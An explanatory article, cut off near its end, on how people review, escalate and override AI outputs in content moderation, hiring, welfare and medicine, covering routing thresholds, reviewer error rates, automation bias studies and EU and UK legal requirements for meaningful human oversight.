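# Human review of AI decisions: how people learn to label, escalate and override model outputs, and what that skill leaves out

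## What people who review AI decisions are asked to do

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks a decision or recommendation made by an AI system, before or after it takes effect. Social media companies use it to check posts that software has flagged, employers to check rankings of job applicants, and public agencies to check benefit claims that a program has scored for fraud risk. The person checking is the reviewer, and the model output is whatever the system gives them, such as a label, score, ranking, draft or recommended action. Review differs from original decision-making, in which a person judges a case from its evidence without starting from a model output.

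### One removed post

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image with a Portuguese title to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. Automated systems at Facebook, Instagram's owner, removed it under the company's rule on adult nudity. The rule had an exception for breast cancer awareness, and anyone who read Portuguese could have told from the title that this was the image's purpose. Facebook restored the post after the Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on the company's content decisions, selected the case, according to the Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*.

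Reviewers often work from a queue. In Coop, for example, an open-source moderation tool from the organisation ROOST, they open a queue and see each item alongside the user's submission history and reputation score, the scores from any classifiers (models that sort content into categories), related reports or appeals, and the company's policies, according to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*. Coop can also blur images or show them in greyscale to protect reviewers from distressing material.

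The reviewer can confirm the removal and leave the post down, or override the model by replacing its decision with a different one, in this case putting the post back. The reviewer can also escalate the case to someone with more expertise or authority. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes how moderators using Ozone, a moderation tool for the network behind Bluesky, can flag a report for senior review and attach a note. With any of these choices, the reviewer may also need to annotate the model output by recording a label, correction or reason, such as "health exception applies".

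The buttons in review software do not always match these categories. ROOST's list of Coop's default choices includes "Ignore", which closes the job with no action. Clicking it overrides the classifier if the classifier flagged a post but left it up, and confirms the removal if the software has already taken the post down.

### When the person comes in

Organisations differ in how much of the system's work a person sees. Routing is the rule for which cases the system settles automatically and which go to a reviewer. It has three common arrangements.

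Some reviewers must approve every decision before it takes effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which leaves under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every test, and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. The four workshops were small and studied how experts experience the task, so they are weak evidence on how many grading errors such checking catches.

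When people review only selected cases, the system makes most decisions and sends some to a person. In Coop, a company writes rules that either act on an item automatically or send it to a queue for human review. The reviewer's skill matters only for the cases that the rules send to the queue.

Some reviewers see a decision only after someone complains about it. In the ICO's example, a bank's model decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. Complaints give reviewers a skewed sample of the model's mistakes, because an applicant who is wrongly accepted has little reason to object, unlike one who is wrongly refused.

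### Moderation, disputes and prioritisation

In content moderation, reviewers apply a company's written policy to posts, images and videos. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that large companies often outsource this work to subcontractors. Their staff must judge flagged material, including graphic violence and child abuse, within seconds and often without mental health support. Mistakes also recur. After a 2020 case, the Oversight Board urged Meta, then called Facebook, to get better at automatically detecting text laid over images, yet Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) covers a later case of the same kind.

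A dispute begins when the person affected contests a decision, such as a refused loan or a deleted post. The reviewer may then receive that person's own account and any new evidence, which the model never had. Winning a dispute does not necessarily fix the system. Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports on a political cartoon that a reviewer had wrongly put into a bank of images for automatic removal. Users successfully appealed the removals, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

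Prioritisation tools sort people or cases so that staff know where to look first. UK public bodies use them to select cases for tax investigation and to score benefit claims for risk, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used one that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. A ranking works as a decision for people at the bottom of a list that staff never finish, even though it looks more like advice.

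### Two ways to be wrong about a model

Automation bias is following a system's output, or lack of output, when the available evidence points the other way. Psychologists call acting on a wrong output an error of commission. For example, a moderator confirms the removal of the cancer awareness post even though its title is in plain view. Missing something the system did not flag is an error of omission, as when a moderator reads through a thread and passes over a threat because no classifier marked it. The bias is much older than today's AI, and experimenters have found it in fields from aviation to mammography.

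Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means giving a model's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. A reviewer who keeps overriding a reliable fraud score also does harm, which is easy to overlook because the reviewer appears diligent. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. At the first, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, they detect its errors and decide whether to override them. At the third, which the researchers call synergy, people correct wrong outputs and trust sound ones well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone.

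Whether a reviewer achieves this depends on how often each of four outcomes occurs.

| | Reviewer keeps the model's decision | Reviewer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model was right** | Correct decision stands | False override |
| **Model was wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong decisions (the bottom row) that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate is the share of the model's correct decisions (the top row) that the reviewer overrides. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect catch rate but also a false override rate of 100%.

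Take 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which the model gets 100 wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5% fixes 60 errors and creates 45 new ones, so 85 wrong decisions remain. If the false override rate is 10%, the reviewer creates 90 new errors and 130 remain, more than if nobody had checked. In general, where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only if

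*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Better models make this condition harder to meet. If the model gets only 20 of the 1,000 wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of them fixes 12, and can afford to spoil no more than 11 of the 980 correct ones before the benefit is gone. (The formula treats all errors as equally costly. Where a missed error does far more damage than a false override, as in cancer screening, a reviewer who adds to the total may still be worth having.)

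Simple accuracy does not show any of this. In the first example, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 90% of the time but catches none of the errors.

Calculating either rate requires ground truth, the correct answer used to score both the model and the reviewer. In moderation, a panel of policy experts can often supply it. In hiring, it is mostly missing because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Organisations can partly address this by adding seeded cases, which have known answers, to the queue to test or train reviewers.

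### What the law expects of a reviewer

European law asks for human review in several places. The EU's AI Act deals with it in Article 14, which covers only "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI inside products that already fall under safety legislation. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what a provider must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

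- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The requirement is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

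None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment did not change Article 14's wording. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's high-risk list, and the most relevant complaint rules for it are in the Digital Services Act.

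Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the legislative history for why legislators chose only this one. They object that the clause makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and management shape how people review. They also doubt that anyone could enforce this duty, because proving automation bias in a particular case requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Even if the duty were enforced, a reviewer could be aware of the bias and still have it.

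Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception allows such decisions, people can generally obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026) points out that human review in data protection law helps to determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and is also a task that organisations must carry out to comply. Organisations therefore have a reason to say that their process includes a person. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

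The UK has already dropped the general prohibition from its own version. Since 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D have permitted these decisions subject to safeguards, although limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". For involvement to be meaningful under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, the reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unchecked.

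The ICO distinguishes "human involvement", which comes before a decision takes effect, from "human intervention", which a person can request after a solely automated decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer of a disputed decision should have all the data the system used and must also consider anything the person adds. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If its reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the ICO advises treating this as a possible sign of a fault in the system.

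A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows most clearly how the test works in practice. A recruitment tool scores candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. It had been talking to more than 30 employers, most of whom believed that their tools only supported decisions, and it frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. Those employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO doesn't say how common the practice was. Still, it is a reason to be careful with surveys like the one the ICO cites elsewhere, in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs.

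All these rules concern the conditions of review (authority, training, information and time), and none specifies what share of the model's errors a reviewer must catch. A reviewer could meet all of the ICO's criteria and still miss most of those errors.

### What the rules take for granted

The EDPS wrote its 2025 paper about this gap. The paper describes common assumptions about human oversight, pairs each with a case, and warns that rules based on these assumptions may leave organisations with unclear duties and people with weak protection.

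The EDPS disputes the assumption that a decision is not automated so long as a person makes the final choice. Its counterexample is HART, a tool that Durham police deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the rating, and the EDPS recommends treating such a system as if it were acting on its own. The example is weaker than it looks, because good reviewers working with a good model would also agree with it frequently. To distinguish undue deference from good review, one would need to know how often officers agreed with HART when it was wrong.

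Reviewers are not always free to override, although human review assumes they are. In the Polish jobseeker system, advisers had formal authority to change a person's category, but heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidelines on when to use that authority stood in their way. Some local managers also discouraged overrides or prohibited them outright.

Rule-makers also tend to assume that reviewers share the aim of the safeguard. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS interprets the case as one where employees had both the power and the understanding to override. If so, more training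 in spotting errors would have changed little.

The assumption that matters most for reviewers' skill is that a person can make up for a poor model. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its makers counted on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, or understood the system too little, to challenge it confidently. The EDPS traces this difficulty to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Over time the operator may lose the ability to do the job unaided, which is known as deskilling. Bainbridge thought that a person who cannot follow the computer's workings in real time can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She was writing about industrial process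 control, and people who review single cases are often better placed. The moderator looking at the breast cancer post can see from the picture that the classifier was wrong, without knowing how it works.

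## Choosing which cases go to a person

A moderator can correct a mistake like the removal of the breast cancer post only if the post reaches their queue, and on large platforms most posts never do. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), or four million posts per reviewer per month. Most routing rules start from an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong about a case and send the case to a person if the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold has to suit the number of reviewers available.

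### How sure the model is

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt asks whether a comment breaks a rule, the probability of "Yes" can serve as a confidence score. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google, 2024) combines this score with an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model flag more comments without a change to the prompt, so it misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms.

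A 30-day trial tested the method on 2,700 items from a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which were wrong. The model would dismiss reports about clearly harmless content and leave the rest to people. With the threshold set so that 95.1% of real violations stayed in the queue, the model could have removed 41.5% of the reviewers' work. People still judged every item during the trial, so it did no harm. In real use, the model would have dismissed about 13 of the roughly 270 violations in a sample of that size without anyone looking at them.

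A confidence score is calibrated if, among the decisions that get a score of 80%, about 80% are right. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, and found all six overconfident. A fairly easy correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on cases with known answers. It cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it doesn't change the order of the cases, so a wrong decision near the top of the confidence ranking stays there.

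Routing depends on how a model's confidence ranks the items. Hu simulated sending people the half of the items on which a model was least confident, and measured the error rate in the other half. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate in this automated half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% overall. For OLMo-2-7B, which misses more than half of harmful content, the rate was 24.7%, compared with 32.2% overall. About a quarter of Gemma's errors and nearly two fifths of OLMo's were therefore in the half that no person would see. Both are small open models. A larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, had an error rate of 4.4% in the automated half.

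### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the chance that the model is wrong about a particular case is *p*, and a wrong decision costs *L*. Leaving the model's decision alone then costs *p* × *L* on average. Sending the case to a person costs *R* for the review, and the outcome may still be wrong. The reviewer may miss the model's error, which has probability *p* × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the catch rate. Or the reviewer may overturn a correct decision, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *f* is the false override rate. Review is worth its cost if

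*p* × *L* > *R* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

Dividing by *L* and collecting the terms gives the routing rule:

*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f* > *R* / *L*.

This is the earlier condition for review to reduce errors, applied to a single case and with the cost of review added. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*R* / *L* + *f*) / (*c* + *f*).

If a review costs $0.50, an error costs $10, and reviewers catch 70% of errors but wrongly override 3% of correct outputs, the threshold for review is an error probability of (0.05 + 0.03) / (0.70 + 0.03), or about 11%. With perfect reviewers, it would be 5%. For a case with an 8% chance of error, a perfect reviewer would save $0.80 on average, which is more than the $0.50 the review costs. The realistic reviewer would save only about $0.28, so the organisation does better not to review the case.

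The threshold rises quickly as reviewers get worse. If the catch rate drops to 40%, only cases with more than about a 19% chance of error are worth sending. The threshold is also about 19% if the catch rate stays at 70% but the false override rate rises to 10%. Even if review were free, the threshold in the original example would be about 4%, because below that point reviewers spoil more decisions than they fix.

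The rule treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but some errors are much easier to correct than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of ordering the review queue, using a test built from 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was enough capacity to review 20% of the total. The first method ranked answers only by their estimated chance of error. The second multiplied that chance by how fixable and how serious the error was, then divided by the cost of review. Both methods selected nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of those selected by the second method, compared with about 43 for the first.

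The value ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Answers that overstated the scope of a claim all fell below the cutoff, because the evidence for such answers rarely points to one clear correction. The test supports the general point that the ranking should take the catch rate into account. But it doesn't show what real reviewers can fix, because no people took part and preset rules determined which errors counted as fixable.

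### When the queue is full

Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds. They remove posts that score above the higher one, keep posts that score below the lower one, and send the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng object that a borderline score is a poor guide to how much a human reviewer could help. One type of post may be harmless on average but vary so widely that a few examples are very harmful. Another may be borderline and vary little, so that either decision does little damage. Reviewers' time is better spent on the first type, even though its average score looks safe.

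Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to how busy reviewers are. When posts surge or fewer people are on shift, posts enter the band faster than reviewers can clear them, and harmful ones remain visible while they wait. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to the queue only if the expected loss that review avoids, over the time people will be viewing the post, exceeds the loss from delaying the review of other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

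In the routing rule above, a long queue has the same effect as a higher review cost. If delay adds $1 to the $0.50 that a review costs, the threshold in the example rises from 11% to about 25%. The threshold falls again when the queue is short.

They prove that if AI decides everything, or people review everything, the average loss compared with an ideal policy can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time. Their evidence is proofs and simulations, and they assume that a reviewer always finds the right answer. If reviewers made mistakes, sending them a post would bring less benefit for the same delay.

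### Predicting a moderation model's errors

A single confidence score leaves out information that a second model can use. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "meta-model" that predicts whether a moderation model's answer is right. The meta-model is a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, fitted on cases with known answers. Its inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers, the gap between the top two, and the confidence that the moderation model reports when asked. The researchers also tried making the moderation model reason step by step before answering, but dropped this because it inflated the model's confidence.

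The other inputs are two special codes that the moderation model can return instead of "no" (0) or "yes" (1). Code 2 means the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a transcript is missing or a video frame is unclear. Code 3 means the definition is inconclusive, because the policy does not cover the case or regions define the term differently. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers, and using policy gaps as a reason to change the guidelines or train the model further.

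The distinction is useful because looking more carefully won't settle a case that the policy doesn't cover. A senior reviewer can't do much about missing evidence either, unless they can obtain more of it. The codes made up under 5% of the data, but removing them raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. The experiments tested how well the codes help to predict errors, not whether the model picks the right code.

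On English texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, the meta-model clearly improved on the best single measure of confidence. For GPT-4o mini, it cut the number of cases sent to people from 331 to 148, out of roughly 900, and the calculated cost from $132 to $38. The chance that a randomly chosen correct decision ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 84% to 93%. On short videos in 12 languages, the meta-model cut reviews for GPT-4o mini from 107 to 80 but brought no cost saving for Qwen3-14B or Llama 3.2 11B.

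The dollar figures need some care because of how the team calculated them:

cost = *L* × missed errors + (*R* − *L*) × caught errors + *R* × needless reviews.

This formula adds the full cost of an error when the system misses it and subtracts the same amount when a reviewer catches it. Ordinary accounting does only one of these. Avoiding a $10 error saves $10, but the formula puts the difference between missing it and catching it at $20.

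The double count halves the threshold for review. For a case with error probability *p*, leaving the decision alone costs *p* × *L*, while sending it to a perfect reviewer costs *R* − *p* × *L*. Review therefore looks worthwhile once *p* exceeds half of *R* / *L*, whereas under ordinary accounting *p* would have to exceed *R* / *L* itself. The team set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so the threshold drops from 64% to 32%. Under the formula, cases between those values go to review even though the reviews cost more than they save. In practice, the team chose the threshold by testing values on held-out data, and the best value was near 50%.

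The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. At the 70% catch rate and 3% false override rate used earlier, reviews this expensive would be worthwhile only for cases with more than a 92% chance of error, and almost no cases would qualify.

Another problem is that the relative costs Bachar and colleagues report for GPT-4o mini fall from 78 to 38 and then rise to 178 as the ratio of review cost to error cost goes from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.9. With the routing decisions held fixed, total cost should rise steadily as reviews get more expensive. The meta-model's better ranking of errors is stronger evidence than the savings.

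### An experiment on what to automate

The best threshold depends on how often people are right at each level of the model's confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured this for fact-checking. Its method is based on one function, *V*(*x*), where *x* is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true and *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing *x*.

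Without a person, the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A designer who cares only about accuracy should therefore follow the routing rule with free review, which automates a case if that probability is higher than *V*(*x*) and otherwise delegates it to a person. *V*(*x*) minus the AI's own accuracy equals *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f*, where the catch rate *c* and the false override rate *f* are those at that level of confidence.

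The approach assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the policy that produced it. If so, measuring *V* once is enough to predict how any mix of automation and delegation would perform.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw an assessment from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. After judging each statement, they learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

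Overall, people with AI assistance were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but the difference was much larger in some cases. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it.

The shape of *V* also determines how much to tell people. The estimated curve is roughly convex, like a shallow U, so average accuracy at two different probabilities is higher than accuracy at their midpoint. Showing people the exact probability should therefore make them more accurate than showing a less precise one.

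In September 2024 the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under every policy. The predictions come from the first stage.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 33% and above 69%, people in between | The AI's exact assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI below 40% and above 67%, people in between | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
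| People, every time | One of three AI assessments: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, every time | The AI's exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, every time | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without AI assistance, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people. The method assumes they are not.

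Automating the cases where the AI was confident worked best because people overrode it too often in those cases, when it was usually right. They did so mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points when people decide every case, while correcting any neglect of the AI's assessment would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was evenly split, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information.

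Professionals may go wrong for a different reason. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in themselves.

Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the AI's assessment raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The confident assessments could have helped people most, but the AI had already decided those cases. Between 33% and 69%, *V* is nearly flat, so knowing the exact figure hardly changes how often people are right. When people had to decide every case, seeing the assessment raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which matters wherever the law requires a person to consider each one.

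A cleverer way of combining the AI's assessment with the person's would also have added little. The researchers calculated that the best possible formula would reach 75.3%, against 74.9% for the best policy they tested. That policy took an average of 20 seconds of a person's time per statement, counting the automated ones, compared with 45 seconds when people decided everything with the AI's assessment.

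### What a better model changes

GPT-4o is now an old model. To estimate what a newer one would do, the researchers kept their measured *V* and replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements best left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
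| Gain from delegating those statements | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

About one statement in seven still goes to a person, but people barely improve on the AI there. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range where delegating to a person helps. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%.

Delegation looks even less worthwhile if review costs money. With GPT-4o, delegating 45.5% of the statements gained 2.3 points, or about 5 points per delegated statement. If an error costs $10, that gain is worth about $0.50 per delegated statement, just enough to pay for the review in the earlier example. With Sol, the gain is about 3 points per delegated statement, worth $0.29. A few of the most uncertain statements might still be worth a person's time, but the group as a whole would not be.

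This is a projection from how people behaved in 2024, and nobody in the experiment worked with the newer model. The participants were also amateurs, and specialists with knowledge the model lacks could have a much higher *V*. But the projection probably understates Sol's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, and in 12 the supposedly correct answer was wrong or ambiguous.

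### What is left in the queue

Routing by confidence changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In Google's pilot, about one report in ten was a real violation. If the model dismissed the reports it was confident were harmless, about one in six of those left would be a real violation, and a larger share of the harmless ones would be borderline. Large platforms may filter cases more than once. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which fast, lightweight classifiers screen everything and slower language models review the unclear cases before any reach a person.

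Reviewers in this position spend their day on cases where the model offers little help and they are often wrong themselves. Knowing how those cases were selected can help them. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy in which the AI settles only the statements it rates as more than 58% likely to be true. When people judged the remaining statements without AI assistance, mixed in with all the others, they got 61.2% of them right. The researchers predict 65.3% if people know that the queue contains only the remaining statements, because they would expect fewer of them to be true.

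The model's confident errors, however, do not enter the queue, so a reviewer can handle thousands of uncertain cases without learning what those errors look like. The model doesn't learn from them either if its new training labels come only from reviewed cases, a problem known as selective sampling. Lykouris and Weng would let an occasional post be reviewed early because its label would improve later decisions, but they choose such posts from types for which the estimates are still uncertain. Under confidence-based routing, the breast cancer image from 2020 would have reached a reviewer only if the classifier had been unsure about it or the user had complained.

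## Reading a case that the model has already judged

The model has usually judged a case before it reaches a reviewer, so the designers of the review software must decide when to show that judgment. Reviewers can see the model's output after judging the case themselves, alongside the case, or before opening it. Coop shows moderators the classifier scores next to the post.

### When to show the output

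A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the model's output forms an opinion that the model cannot have influenced. The organisation also gets one answer from before the reviewer saw the output and one from after, so it can check whether the output changed the reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better. But the reviewer has to work through every case in full, including the easy ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) surveys alternatives to showing the AI's recommendation and explanation upfront. These alternatives reduce over-reliance, but users like them less and some of the methods take longer.

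Whether judging first is worth the extra time depends on the case. Suppose it adds $0.25 to the cost of a review and raises the catch rate from 70% to 80%, with no change in false overrides. If an error costs $10 and the model has a probability *p* of being wrong, the higher catch rate saves 0.10 × *p* × $10, or *p* dollars, on average. On these figures, judging first saves money only when the model has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

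Evidence from medical imaging is mixed on whether showing the case and the model's judgement together saves time. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions. RSNA, the North American radiology society that publicised the results, reports that the radiologists were more accurate with the AI, with no evidence of a change in reading time. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (CAD is computer-aided detection), boxes around suspicious areas helped radiologists find the abnormality sooner but made the whole reading longer.

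Seeing the model's output alongside a case also affects the reviewer's judgment. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes experiments in which 977 students and professionals chose research abstracts for a literature review. Some saw an AI recommendation to include the abstract, some saw that the AI disapproved of it, and others saw neither. The AI's opinion consistently shifted their decisions, while the journal's prestige had only a limited effect.

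It is less clear that judging first protects people. In one part of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses, though radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the software. People can also change an opinion they formed in advance, as an experiment with pathologists shows.

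### How far people move towards the model

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert assessed 20 images without AI, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI estimates came from a real detection model that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

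Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice. If *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Going halfway is sensible if the advice is independent and about as accurate as one's own estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, reports that people in earlier research typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice. General practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%.

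The pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time, scoring 0.55 on a closely related measure with the countdown and 0.49 without it. More experienced pathologists relied on it less, and so did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Relying on the AI mostly helped. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

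One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate put the sample on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 cases, a pathologist who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 cases, a pathologist switched from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing the AI's estimate.

The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is their share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must have been higher among initially correct judgments that were followed by wrong advice. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and pathologists often disagree about the percentages being estimated, so some of the 38 judgments might have changed on a second look anyway.

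Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition, but it did make the errors larger. In the reversed cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With so few cases, this is only suggestive, and some earlier experiments found that time pressure increased reliance on automation while others found that it reduced it. Pathologists, like moderators, also more often face a pile of cases to finish by the end of the day than a countdown on each image.

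### When the model misses something

The pathologists always had a number to react to. But detection systems often show nothing, which a reviewer can easily take to mean there is nothing to find.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10 readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers chose the cases to include many of the tool's real errors: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly flagged.

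The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers the tool had missed when they worked without AI, but only 39% when they worked with it. Eye tracking showed that with AI they also paused on slightly fewer points per second in these images (0.44 instead of 0.47). This difference is small compared with the fall in cancers caught, so less searching may explain only part of it.

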